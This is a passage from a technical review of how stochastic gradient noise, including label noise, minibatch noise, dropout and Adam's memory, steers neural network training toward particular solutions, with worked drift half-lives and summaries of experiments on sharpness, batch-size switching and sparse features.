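When the noise is uneven, weight decay and gradient fluctuation pull the stretching factors toward different values. The predicted factor lies strictly between the fourth root of λᵢ and 1, however strong the weight decay. For a direction with noise variance λᵢ = 1/16, at the settings of the five-run experiment, weight decay of γ = 0.01 is predicted to raise the factor from 0.5 to about 0.85. The measured singular values closely matched such predictions, so the solution still depended on the noise under moderate weight decay.

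### How sharp can the selected solution be?

Noise can lead to arbitrarily sharp solutions, according to Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* They studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of matrices, and solved exactly for the minimisers of the entropic loss as the learning rate goes to zero. These minimisers all have the same Hessian eigenvalues. They are the flattest solutions only when the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs.

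Otherwise the trace depends on κ, the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. For a network with D layers, the trace lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ. The largest eigenvalue has similar bounds when the axes of the noise, inputs and target function line up.

One of their experiments used a network with three layers and two outputs, with noise standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Their formula gives a trace of about 258 here, while the flattest solution has a trace of 12. The uneven noise made the networks sharper during training, and runs with different initial scales converged to the same trace. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through a run, the sharpening stopped. This is good evidence that the noise caused the sharpening, because known forms of sharpening in full-batch training would have continued.

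Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and in a classifier of handwritten digits, though these tests are further from the theory. Several of the networks had only four hidden units and learned from a target network with 100, so they probably had no surface of perfect solutions to move along. In the digit experiment, Xu and colleagues added noise to the labels and passed the results through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into probabilities. Because the softmax is nonlinear, changing the noise also changed the average labels, and therefore the loss.

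Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect might explain why language models become sharper during training, since function words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They didn't test this directly, and their theory covers only small learning rates. They note that large ones might suppress the sharpening.

### Why researchers linked minibatch noise to flatness

An older line of work studied which solutions SGD can stay near. It began with a toy problem in Wu, Ma and E's *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018). The loss is the average over two examples and has two minima, both with curvature 2. At the first minimum, each example's loss also has curvature 2. At the second, the two examples' losses have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8.

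Near a minimum, a step on an example with curvature h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of η = 0.7, full-batch gradient descent multiplies this distance by −0.4 at both minima, so it can converge to either. SGD uses one example at a time, and at the second minimum it multiplies the distance by 0.86 or −1.66 with equal probability. The average squared distance therefore grows by 75% per step, and the run escapes to the first minimum. The two minima are equally flat, but SGD leaves the second because its curvature is spread less evenly across the examples.

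For larger networks, the stability condition of Wu, Ma and E requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η and the non-uniformity, a measure of how much curvature varies between examples, to be at most about √B/η. Wu, Ma and E tested this on a network that full-batch training had fitted to images of clothing, some with random labels. With η = 0.1, the solution's non-uniformity of 51.7 was above the limit of 20 for batches of 4 but below the limit of 100 for batches of 100. As predicted, SGD moved away from the solution when it used batches of 4 and stayed there when it used batches of 100.

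Smaller batches also gave flatter solutions in their experiments, but the theory did not explain why. Sharpness and non-uniformity happened to rise and fall together across the networks they trained.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, supplied a direct link to flatness. They observed that minibatch noise is concentrated in steep directions and grows with the loss. If noise raises the loss near a sharp solution, the noise itself becomes stronger and raises the loss further. A solution can resist this feedback only if

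√(sum of squared Hessian eigenvalues) ≤ (1/η)·√(B/μ₀)

where μ₀ measures how strongly the noise is aligned with the curvature. Beyond this limit the expected loss grows exponentially, and in small experiments SGD left sharp solutions within about ten steps. The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. For image classifiers of two standard designs trained on CIFAR-10, the measured curvature stayed below the limit and in some cases came close to it.

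The proof assumes squared loss, one output, zero training loss and a network that behaves linearly near the solution. It also assumes the alignment, which Wu, Wang and Su proved for some linear and random-feature models and measured in other models. Recent measurements support the alignment, at least roughly. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares the noise variance of each weight with the matching diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, a gradient-based stand-in for curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity was 0.997 for SGD and 0.992 for Adam, averaged over three seeds. The comparison ignores correlations between weights.

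Noise that aligns with curvature also need not be proportional to it. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that noise grows faster than linearly with curvature. If such noise persisted at a solution, then by the valley argument the drift would penalise the steepest directions more heavily than a trace penalty does.

The stability limit rules out solutions that are too sharp for a given learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't favor any of the remaining solutions over others. Once a run fits the data perfectly at a stable solution, minibatch noise vanishes and the run stays there. The stability limit is compatible with the sharpening that Xu and colleagues found, which involves noise that never vanishes and learning rates small enough for sharp solutions to be stable.

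### Minibatch noise in Adam

Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and past squared gradients. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly old gradients fade from these averages, and values closer to 1 mean longer memory. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculated how this memory changes the loss that Adam effectively lowers.

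They measure sharpness by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which approximates how much the loss can rise when every weight moves by a small fixed amount. Without minibatch noise, Adam's memory multiplies this measure by a coefficient of

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

A positive coefficient penalises sharpness. At the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, it is 9 − 999 = −990, which pushes full-batch Adam toward sharper regions. Minibatch noise adds a positive term proportional to the noise scale divided by the batch size. The noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient.

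As a result, the effect of β₂ reverses with batch size. With β₁ at 0.9, raising β₂ weakens the penalty on sharpness when the batch is much larger than twice the noise scale, and strengthens it when the batch is much smaller. Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text until it overfitted, and in a 280-million-parameter language model after a single pass through about 25 billion tokens.

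They describe the predictions as directional, because the calculation drops several terms and replaces each weight's noise level with an average. The calculation is also of little use for describing movement among perfect solutions, where the full gradient is zero, so the noise scale is infinite and the approximation breaks down. The result applies to Adam's path through regions where the loss still has a slope.

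### Different weights for the same network

Arditi and colleagues changed which solution training should reach by replacing each matrix Wₗ with a product AₗBₗ of two trainable square matrices. They kept the data, the noise and the set of functions that the network could represent the same. The gradient for each factor contains the other factor, so if both are zero, every example's gradient is also zero. The fluctuation vanishes only at this point on the solution manifold. Both residual branches, the parts of the network that the skip connections bypass, should therefore shrink to zero, whether the noise is uniform or uneven.

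Each condition had six runs, all starting from the same nonzero branches and training for 800,000 steps in 16 dimensions, with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 64. With uniform noise, the combined contribution of the two branches fell to 0.16% of the size of the input in the factored network and remained at 91% in the original one. With uneven noise, the corresponding figures were 0.16% and 120%. When the branches contained ReLU units, their contribution ended at 0.3% in factored form and at 80% or more otherwise.

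The solution with all factors at zero is also perfectly flat, because the loss there depends only on products of small weights, so its second derivative is zero. Uneven noise therefore leads away from the flattest solution in one version of the network and towards it in the other. Whether noise favours flatness depends on how the weights parameterise the network as well as on the noise.

### Does the function change?

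In the linear experiments, uneven noise hardly changes what the networks learn. The training inputs point in every direction, so the data determine the output for every possible input and leave open only how the layers divide the computation. The original linear networks deviated from the identity by 0.8% of the input's size, and the factored ones by 0.14%. For the digit classifier and the small transformers, Xu and colleagues measured curvature but not predictions on new inputs, so their results don't show whether uneven noise changed what those networks learned.

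In the other experiments, the function did change. When Wu, Ma and E switched from full-batch training to SGD near a perfect solution, the run moved to another perfect solution with better test accuracy. β₂ affected how well Cattaneo and Shigida's small transformer predicted unseen text. Neither experiment tested whether runs with different seeds ended up making the same predictions on particular inputs. A stability limit can exclude many solutions and still allow many different functions.

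Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, show how the choice of weights can favour particular functions. They start with a coefficient built as a product, w = uv. Noise shrinks the imbalance between u and v to zero if η² times the average fourth power of the loss's slope in w is less than twice the slope's average square. Aladrah and colleagues then calculate that the amount of weight space near balance corresponding to each value of w is proportional to 1/|w|, so it is concentrated around zero. When the data leave w undetermined, this geometry favours small coefficients.

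They then reversed the procedure and designed a formula to favour the values −1 and +1:

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

If the noise meets a certain condition, training drives u to zero, which leaves w = ½v(3 − v²). This curve has turning points at v = −1 and v = 1, where w is −1 and +1. Near a turning point, small changes in v barely affect w, so the gradient and its noise shrink and the weights tend to stay there. In simulations where the task was to recover interactions of strength −1 or +1 in a physical model of magnetic spins, the design performed about as well as a tuned explicit penalty.

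The volume calculation assumes that w settles much faster than the imbalance, and runs don't necessarily end in the region of weight space with the larger volume. The designed formula also treats −1 and +1 the same. If the data don't determine the sign of a coefficient, different runs can give it size 1 but opposite signs.

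## Is the drift fast enough to matter in a real training run?

Noise can select among equally good solutions only if the drift moves the network far enough before training stops. For a small learning rate η, gradient descent takes about 1/η steps to reach the solution manifold. Moving a fixed distance along the manifold then takes about 1/(ησ²) steps under dropout and about 1/(η²σ²) under label noise. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which is p/(1 − p) for dropout that switches off each neuron with probability p, and the variance of the label errors for label noise.

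| Learning rate η | Steps to reach the manifold | Steps to drift, dropout with p = 10% | Steps to drift, label noise with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, because the constant factors differ between networks. The trend down each column is more reliable than a comparison across a row. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the drift ten times slower under dropout but a hundred times slower under label noise.

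### Why dropout acts sooner than label noise

Shalova and colleagues derive this ordering from the effect of noise on the average loss. They write the noisy loss as L̂(w, ζ), where ζ is a list of random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², drawn afresh at each step. Setting ζ to zero gives the ordinary loss L(w). For small noise, the gradient at each step is approximately

∇L(w) + (terms linear in ζ) + (terms quadratic in ζ)

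On the solution manifold, ∇L is zero and the terms linear in the noise average to zero, but the quadratic terms average to σ²∇Reg(w), where Reg is half the sum of the second derivatives of L̂ with respect to the noise variables. Each step therefore moves the weights by about ησ²∇Reg on average, so they move a fixed distance in about 1/(ησ²) steps.

Dropout produces this direct push because switching off neurons raises the average loss by an amount that depends on the weights. Label noise doesn't produce this push, because it raises the average loss by the same amount whatever the weights are. If a network outputs f for an example with label y, and the noise ζ added to the label has mean zero and variance σ², then the average of (f − y − ζ)² is (f − y)² + σ², and the gradient of the constant σ² is zero.

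Under label noise, only a random kick of size ησ remains at each step. Independent kicks add up to a random walk whose squared distance after k steps is about kη²σ², so the weights take about 1/(η²σ²) steps to move a fixed distance. The drift that label noise causes indirectly, through the jitter across the valley, is equally slow. Shalova and colleagues simulated noise with and without a direct push on the same two-weight loss, with η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01. The formulas give 1,000 steps with the push and 10,000 without it, and the simulated weights also moved much more slowly without it.

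Pure minibatch noise causes no motion on either time scale when the network fits every example. Choosing a random batch multiplies each example's loss by a random factor that averages to 1, so it leaves the average loss unchanged and gives no direct push. It gives no kicks either, because minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect solution. Shalova and colleagues proved this for a slightly modified version of SGD that includes each example in each batch independently, so the batch size varies. They also found that adding minibatch noise to dropout doesn't change the limiting drift, and adding it to label noise changes the drift's speed but not its direction.

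### Half-lives in the two-weight network

In the network with solutions w₁w₂ = 1, label noise shrinks the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by an average fraction of about η²σ² per step, so the imbalance halves about every ln 2/(η²σ²) steps. With σ = 1 and one example per batch, the half-life is about 69 steps at η = 0.1, 6,900 at η = 0.01 and 690,000 at η = 0.001.

Hofmann gives a more exact rate near the balanced solution, η²σ²/(1 − η), which lowers the first figure to 62 and barely changes the others. The formula holds for weak noise, and Hofmann's simulations go up to σ = 0.08, so applying it at σ = 1 is an extrapolation. That noise level is also high, since the label errors are as large as the label itself. With σ = 0.1, every half-life is 100 times longer.

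Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B and so multiplies the half-life by B. At η = 0.01, a batch of 256 raises the half-life from 6,900 steps to about 1.8 million. A larger batch also uses up the data in fewer steps. At a fixed learning rate, an eightfold increase in batch size therefore reduces the total drift over a fixed amount of data by a factor of 64.

### What the two-weight network leaves out

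The learning rate alone says little about speed, because the effect of a step depends on the curvature. Suppose the input is s instead of 1 and the label is y. Repeating the calculation gives a half-life of

4 ln 2 · y²/((ηh)²σ²)

where h is the curvature at the balanced solution. The learning rate appears only in the product ηh, which has to stay below 2 for training to be stable. If ηh = 1 and the label errors are a tenth the size of the label, the half-life is 277 steps, whether η is 0.1 or 0.0001. A large network has directions with very different curvatures, so it has no single half-life, and the drift may be fast in some directions and negligible in others.

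Momentum speeds up the drift. It adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. For small η, this acts like raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − β). With the common setting β = 0.9, the effective learning rate is ten times larger and the drift under label noise is a hundred times faster.

Learning-rate decay slows the drift, because the total distance depends on the sum of η² over all steps. Decaying η linearly to zero produces one third of the drift of a constant learning rate. Cosine decay to zero, another common schedule, produces three eighths.

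Weight decay can rebalance the layers much faster than label noise does. If it shrinks every weight by a fraction ηγ at each step, it halves the imbalance in about ln 2/(2ηγ) steps. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, that is about 3,500 steps, compared with 690,000 for label noise with σ = 1. So in a run with weight decay, balanced layers don't show that noise balanced them.

Adam needs a separate calculation, because it adapts the step size of each weight. Suppose that label noise makes up most of the gradient and that Adam's memory is long compared with the time the jitter takes to settle. The noise level and the batch size then cancel. Applying the valley argument to the rescaled steps gives the difference w₁ − w₂ a half-life of about

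1.4 · (w/η)² steps

where w is the size of each weight at the balanced solution. The ratio w/η is roughly the number of steps Adam would need to move a weight by its own size.

With no memory, Adam moves every weight by η at each step. Two positive weights then move by the same amount in the same direction, so w₁ − w₂ never changes and the weights don't drift toward balance. Practical settings lie between these extremes, so the formula is best read as the fastest drift to expect from Adam in this example.

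### Comparison with actual step counts

The experiments that showed the drift most clearly were very long. At the learning rate and batch size that Arditi and colleagues used for their factored networks, the two-weight network with σ = 1 has a half-life of about 111,000 steps, so their 800,000-step runs would last about seven half-lives.

Image classifiers usually train for far fewer steps, but with momentum and fairly large learning rates. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images. They trained for 12,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and momentum of 0.9. For σ = 1, these settings give the two-weight network a half-life of about 90 steps with batches of 32 and 1,400 steps with batches of 512. For σ = 0.1, the half-lives are about 9,000 and 140,000 steps. Whether the drift is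 fast enough to matter in such a run therefore depends mostly on how much the labels vary.

Vyas and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, for about 4,800 steps, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0006. For weights of size 1, the Adam formula gives a half-life of 3.9 million steps. For weights of size 0.02, a common starting scale in language models, it gives about 1,500 steps. Depending on the size of the weights, the run could be far too short for the drift to matter, or it could last about three half-lives.

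Large pretraining runs have more steps but often lower learning rates. Training on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of four million takes 250,000 steps. With weights of size 0.02 and η = 0.0001, the difference between the two weights has a half-life of about 55,000 steps, so the run lasts 4.5 half-lives at a constant learning rate, or the equivalent of 1.7 with cosine decay. The drift is much smaller in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. At η = 0.00001, the half-life is 5.5 million steps, and 5,000 steps would shrink the difference by less than 0.1%.

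These figures make it unlikely that this kind of drift selects among equally good solutions during a short fine-tuning run, but they don't rule it out in pretraining. However, they come from a network with two weights and squared loss, and a language model's weights may drift much faster or slower in some directions.

### Does noise matter when the data never repeats?

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, and their loss never reaches zero because the same context can continue in different ways. The next word therefore behaves like a randomly drawn label, so minibatch noise persists throughout pretraining.

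Some direct evidence from small models shows that noise remains large relative to the average gradient. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured the gradient noise scale in models with 14 to 70 million weights. The scale was often higher when text was in random order than when it was arranged by linguistic measures, particularly late in training. This doesn't show that the noise itself is growing, because a shrinking average gradient can also raise the noise scale.

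Fresh data alone doesn't sustain the gradient noise. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn a fixed target matrix from a stream of new random inputs. Their theory predicted that SGD would end at the same solution as gradient flow when the labels were exact, and that label noise would leave the final weights spread around the solution. In simulations, the networks still learned the components of the target from largest to smallest, and noise mainly delayed each one. However, the theory assumes that the layers are already balanced, so it leaves out the drift that changes the imbalance.

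To test whether persistent noise changes what a network learns, Vyas and colleagues compared small and large batches in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ConvNext-T, and in the language model GPT-2-small. When the networks trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, small batches eventually gave better test results, as many earlier experiments had found. When the data was new at every step, large batches gave better results after any given number of steps, and the only advantage of small batches was that each step needed less computation. For ConvNext-T, ten passes through randomly altered images stood in for new data.

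This result could mean that small-batch training leads to a different and worse kind of solution, or that it follows the same path as large-batch training with some added noise. To tell these apart, Vyas and colleagues raised GPT-2-small's batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with the large batch from the start, shifted later in time. For ResNet-18, the curves matched without any shift. When they switched from large to small batches, the loss quickly rose to the small-batch curve and followed it. Vyas and colleagues call the shared path the "golden path".

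They also compared the networks' predictions by averaging the difference between the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible answer. After the switch to a large batch, a network differed from one trained with large batches throughout by almost exactly as much as two large-batch networks with different seeds differed from each other. The ResNet-18 test switched from 32 to 512 images per batch after 1,500 of the 12,000 steps. The GPT-2-small results are averages over three pairs of seeds.

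This is good evidence that the early noise did not noticeably change the kind of function the networks learned. Weights that had drifted along the solution manifold would not return quickly when the noise fell, because no slope in the loss would pull them back. Any large change in the function should therefore have remained visible after the switch.

The comparison would still miss several effects that matter for ties. The benchmark was the difference between seeds, so matching it means the noise level added little to the existing disagreement, not that the networks agreed. The test data also came from the same source as the training data, so a network could switch between equally predictive cues without changing its predictions. The comparison also can't detect changes in weights that don't change the function. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the weights follow a common path, and they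 note that a simple version of that claim is false.

The GPT-2-small result is also harder to interpret because those runs used Adam. In the two-weight calculation, batch size cancels out under Adam when noise dominates the gradient, so small and large batches might produce equally fast drift. Comparing them would then show no difference even if the drift had been substantial. This objection doesn't apply to the ResNet-18 runs, which used SGD with momentum.

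Vyas and colleagues also support the golden path with a theorem. For a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength, the average of many SGD runs follows noiseless gradient descent exactly. But the drift along a valley comes from the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for a quadratic loss, so the theorem's assumptions exclude this drift.

More recently, *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the switch at a much larger scale, in language models with up to 1.1 billion weights trained on up to a trillion tokens. According to the paper, the developers of GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all raised the batch size during pretraining. In the experiments, after a switch from small to large batches, the loss quickly matched that of a model trained with large batches throughout. For a fixed amount of data, switching late gave better results than switching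 early or keeping the batch size constant.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found a similar benefit from raising the batch size during training, which gave a slightly lower final loss than using small batches throughout and took 43% fewer steps. Using large batches throughout gave the worst final loss. The large-batch result is consistent with Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs after equal numbers of steps. With a fixed amount of data, large batches allow fewer steps, and the harm from taking fewer steps can outweigh the benefit of lower noise.

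Wang and colleagues explain the quick recovery with a formula for how training forgets noise. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, noise from a time u ago contributes to the current loss in proportion to

(u + 1)^−(2 − 1/β)

where β describes how quickly the strengths of the features fall off, from the strongest to the weakest. For β = 1.5, noise from 1,000 time units ago counts about one ten-thousandth as much as noise from the present. The formula comes from linear regression, in which the data determine a single best predictor. It can explain why the loss recovers after the noise falls, but in that model there are no tied solutions for the noise to choose between. The large experiments also compared only losses, not the features that the models used.

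## Does noise make a network rely on fewer features?

The simplest model in which noise changes the features a network uses is the diagonal linear network. It multiplies each input by two trainable weights and adds up the results:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + …

The output is still linear in x, but each coefficient βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ is a product of two weights. The hyperbola example is therefore a diagonal network with a single input. A feature here is one of the inputs, and the network relies on fewer features when more of its coefficients are zero. If there are fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

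Label noise moves the weights toward a lower Hessian trace, which is easy to calculate for this network. The slope of the output is vⱼxⱼ with respect to uⱼ and uⱼxⱼ with respect to vⱼ. Squaring these slopes and averaging over the examples gives

trace = m₁(u₁² + v₁²) + m₂(u₂² + v₂²) + …

where mⱼ is the average of xⱼ². In this network, then, label noise acts like weight decay with a different strength for each input. For a given coefficient βⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when the two weights have the same size, and it then equals 2|βⱼ|. The lowest trace available for a given set of coefficients is therefore

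2(m₁|β₁| + m₂|β₂| + …)

This is a weighted penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. The slope of an absolute value stays the same down to zero, so the penalty keeps shrinking small coefficients until they reach zero. A penalty on their squares would have almost no slope near zero, so it would leave many small coefficients in place.

Suppose three inputs have the same average square, x₁ = x₂ + x₃ in every training example, and the label equals x₁. If the data contain no other such relation, the coefficients that fit the data perfectly are (1 − s, s, s) for any number s. Their absolute values add up to 1 when s = 0 and to more than 1 otherwise, so label noise should drive s to 0 and leave only the first input in use. The sum of squares is smallest at s = ⅓, where the coefficients are ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓ and the network uses all three inputs. On a test input with x₂ = 1 and the other two inputs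 at 0, the solution with s = 0 outputs 0 and the one with s = ⅓ outputs ⅓.

### Starting size and the number of examples

Noiseless training can also find sparse solutions in this network, but only if the weights start small. Suppose instead that u starts at 100 and v at 0. To produce a coefficient of 1, v only has to reach 0.01, and u hardly changes. Training then resembles fitting the coefficients directly, which leads to the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. This is lazy training, also called the kernel regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear function of its weights.

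If both weights start near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other. The coefficients with the strongest gradients grow first, while the rest stay close to zero. This is called the rich, or feature-learning, regime. As the starting size goes to zero, gradient flow approaches the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, but training becomes slow because the loss has a saddle point where all the weights are zero.

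With label noise, SGD does not need a small initialization to find a sparse solution. Li and colleagues proved this for labels generated by a κ-sparse target, a linear function in which only κ of the d coefficients are nonzero. When the inputs are Gaussian or random ±1 values, SGD with label noise recovers the target from on the order of κ ln d examples, and no method can improve on that order. For κ = 5 and d = 10,000, κ ln d is about 46, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

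Noiseless gradient descent from very large initial weights needs on the order of d examples, where d is the number of inputs. Li and colleagues showed that with n examples, its expected test error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero. In the same problem with 10,000 inputs, 1,000 examples would remove at most a tenth of that error on average. They assumed fully lazy training, which is the limit as the initial weights grow.

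The label-noise theorem covers almost every starting point, and the solution with the lowest trace is unique apart from sign changes in the weights that leave the function the same. In this setting, noise therefore selects the same coefficients whatever the seed. This guarantee is stronger than convergence to some nearly stationary point. It was difficult to prove because the places where the drift could stop all lie where some weight is exactly zero, at the edge of the solution manifold, and Li and colleagues had to show that the drift doesn't get stuck at the wrong ones. The theorem requires a sparse target, a sufficiently small learning rate η and a number of steps proportional to 1/η², but it gives no usable values for η or the number of steps.

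HaoChen, Lee and colleagues proved an earlier version in *Shape Matters* (2020) for coefficients of the form v², with every target coefficient equal to 0 or 1. The proof required about κ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a learning rate that changed in three stages. It also required label errors far larger than the labels, of order τ²d² or more, where τ is the starting size of each weight.

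The more useful part of their paper compares label noise with other noise. A label error s changes each weight from v to v(1 + ηsx), so the change is proportional to the weight. Equal percentage gains and losses leave a weight smaller than before, and a weight near zero barely changes. Gaussian noise of constant strength has neither property. HaoChen and colleagues proved that if there are at most a third as many examples as inputs, weights trained with such noise never settle into a stable distribution, even when the correct value of every coefficient is zero.

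A similar contrast appeared when VGG19, an image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved the results by around 15%, enough to match small-batch training. Adding Gaussian noise improved them by only around 2%, even at its best setting.

In *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) proved that a continuous-time version of label-noise training solves a Lasso problem, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. They also gave conditions under which this training identifies the correct nonzero coefficients.

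### Sparse solutions without label noise

Ordinary minibatch noise disappears once the network fits every example, but it can influence the solution before then. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out this influence for a continuous-time model of SGD. The run ends, with high probability, at the solution that gradient flow would have reached from smaller initial weights. For each coefficient, the noise multiplies the effective starting size by

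exp(−2ηmⱼA)

where A is the area under the curve of training loss against time. A run whose loss falls slowly has a larger area, so it behaves as if it had started from smaller weights and finds a sparser solution.

Pesme and colleagues tested this with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 nonzero target coefficients. SGD generalised better than full-batch descent at every initial weight size they report. Minibatch noise also led two SGD runs from the same initial weights to different solutions, both sparser than the full-batch one. The run with the larger area under its training loss curve had the lower validation loss.

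Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, removed the continuous-time approximation and allowed large steps. Their formula follows from the same arithmetic as the two-weight example. If g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to one coefficient uv, a step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²g². If u starts at √2·α and v at 0, the imbalance starts at 2α². Multiplying the changes from all the steps gives

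α_eff² = α² × |1 − η²g₁²| × |1 − η²g₂²| × …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes at successive steps. For small steps, the logarithm of α² falls by about η² times the sum of the squared gradients. Even and colleagues proved that, if training converges to a perfect fit, it ends close to where gradient flow would end from the effective starting size α_eff. This holds for any sequence of step sizes and any batch size. They also proved that training does converge when the steps are below a certain limit.

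### Why large steps help SGD and hurt full-batch descent

Even and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent using 20 examples, 30 inputs, 3 nonzero target coefficients and α = 0.1. As the step size increased, test loss fell for SGD but rose for full-batch descent. Larger steps reduce the effective starting size in both methods, so one might have expected both to find sparser solutions.

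The two methods shrink the effective starting sizes in different patterns. When these sizes are small, the penalty on coefficient j is approximately

ln(1/α_eff,ⱼ) × |βⱼ|

If all the effective sizes shrink equally, every coefficient gets the same penalty and training selects the sparse solution. If they shrink mainly for the coefficients that the target uses, the penalty is largest on the correct features.

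A calculation for the first step shows how this happens. Suppose the three target coefficients equal 1, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and all the coefficients start at zero. Under SGD with a batch of one example, the squared slope averages 5 for the three correct coefficients and 3 for the others. Under full-batch descent with 20 examples, the averages are 1.2 and 0.15, so the ratio rises from 5 to 3 to 8 to 1. Averaging over the batch cancels most of the gradient on irrelevant inputs. This is normally an advantage, but here it means that large steps build up a penalty almost entirely on the features the network needs.

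Even and colleagues ran each method 100 times with different random inputs, using 50 examples, 100 inputs and 4 nonzero coefficients. The shrinkage was fairly uniform across coefficients under SGD but concentrated on the 4 nonzero ones under full-batch descent. They observed that the first few steps largely determine this pattern, but could not prove it for the whole run. The difference between the methods is greatest near the largest step size at which training still converges (the edge of stability), because the shrinkage becomes very large there.

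The result depends on the inputs being independent and having the same scale, which makes the single-example gradients nearly even across coefficients. If one input had much larger values than the others, the gradients for its coefficient would also be larger, and SGD would penalise that coefficient more.

### Do deeper networks also become sparser?

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, looked for the same effect in deeper networks. They first rewrote SGD as full-batch gradient descent with noisy labels. A step on one randomly chosen example out of n is the same as a step on all n after changing the labels so that the chosen example's error is n times larger and every other error is zero. These label changes average to zero, and their variance is proportional to the training loss.

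Minibatch noise would normally fade as the network fits the data. But with a large learning rate, the weights can bounce between the two sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling while it is still well above zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this loss stabilisation and proved that it can continue forever in a model with one weight. While it lasts, minibatch noise keeps a roughly constant strength and should act like label noise. Lowering the learning rate later lets the network fit the data.

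They have no proof beyond the simple models, but they conjecture that in networks generally this noise shrinks the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, except where the network needs them to fit the data. In a ReLU network, the noise would then favour neurons that are active on few training examples.

To test the idea, they measured the average fraction of neurons in a layer that are active on a training example, counting neurons as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. A score of 100% means every neuron is active and distinct, and lower scores mean sparser features. They trained without weight decay because it could have produced sparsity by itself.

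In diagonal networks with 80 examples, 200 inputs and 20 nonzero target coefficients, keeping the large learning rate for longer (10%, 30% or 50% of the run) gave sparser coefficients and a lower final test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also went through loss stabilisation, but it gave much less sparsity and no improvement in test loss. So in these networks, the full effect required gradient noise as well as a loss that stayed high.

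They then repeated the 12-point curve-fitting task that Blanc and colleagues used to study label noise. Without any added label noise, a ReLU network with 100 neurons learned a simple curve made of a few nearly straight pieces. With somewhat larger steps, the network became too simple to fit all the points. In another experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each on 50 examples labelled by a network with 2 neurons per layer. All the step-size schedules reached the same training loss, but longer periods of large steps gave sparser features and lower test loss.

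The largest tests used DenseNet-100, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Near the end of the network, the sparsity score was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation or momentum, test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 showed similar patterns on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

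These large effects make it likely that large-step SGD leads to sparser activity in real image classifiers. The role of the noise is less certain. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch descent at large steps in diagonal networks, but in the DenseNet experiments they changed only the step size and its schedule. Several small networks became sparser in simulations with noise but not in simulations without it, which supports their explanation. They also say nobody has established whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images.

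A lower sparsity score also doesn't mean that the network uses fewer cues, because one neuron can respond to a combination of colour and shape, and several neurons can respond to different aspects of colour. Nor does the score show which features the network uses, so two runs could both score 15% and rely on different features.

### From lazy training to feature learning

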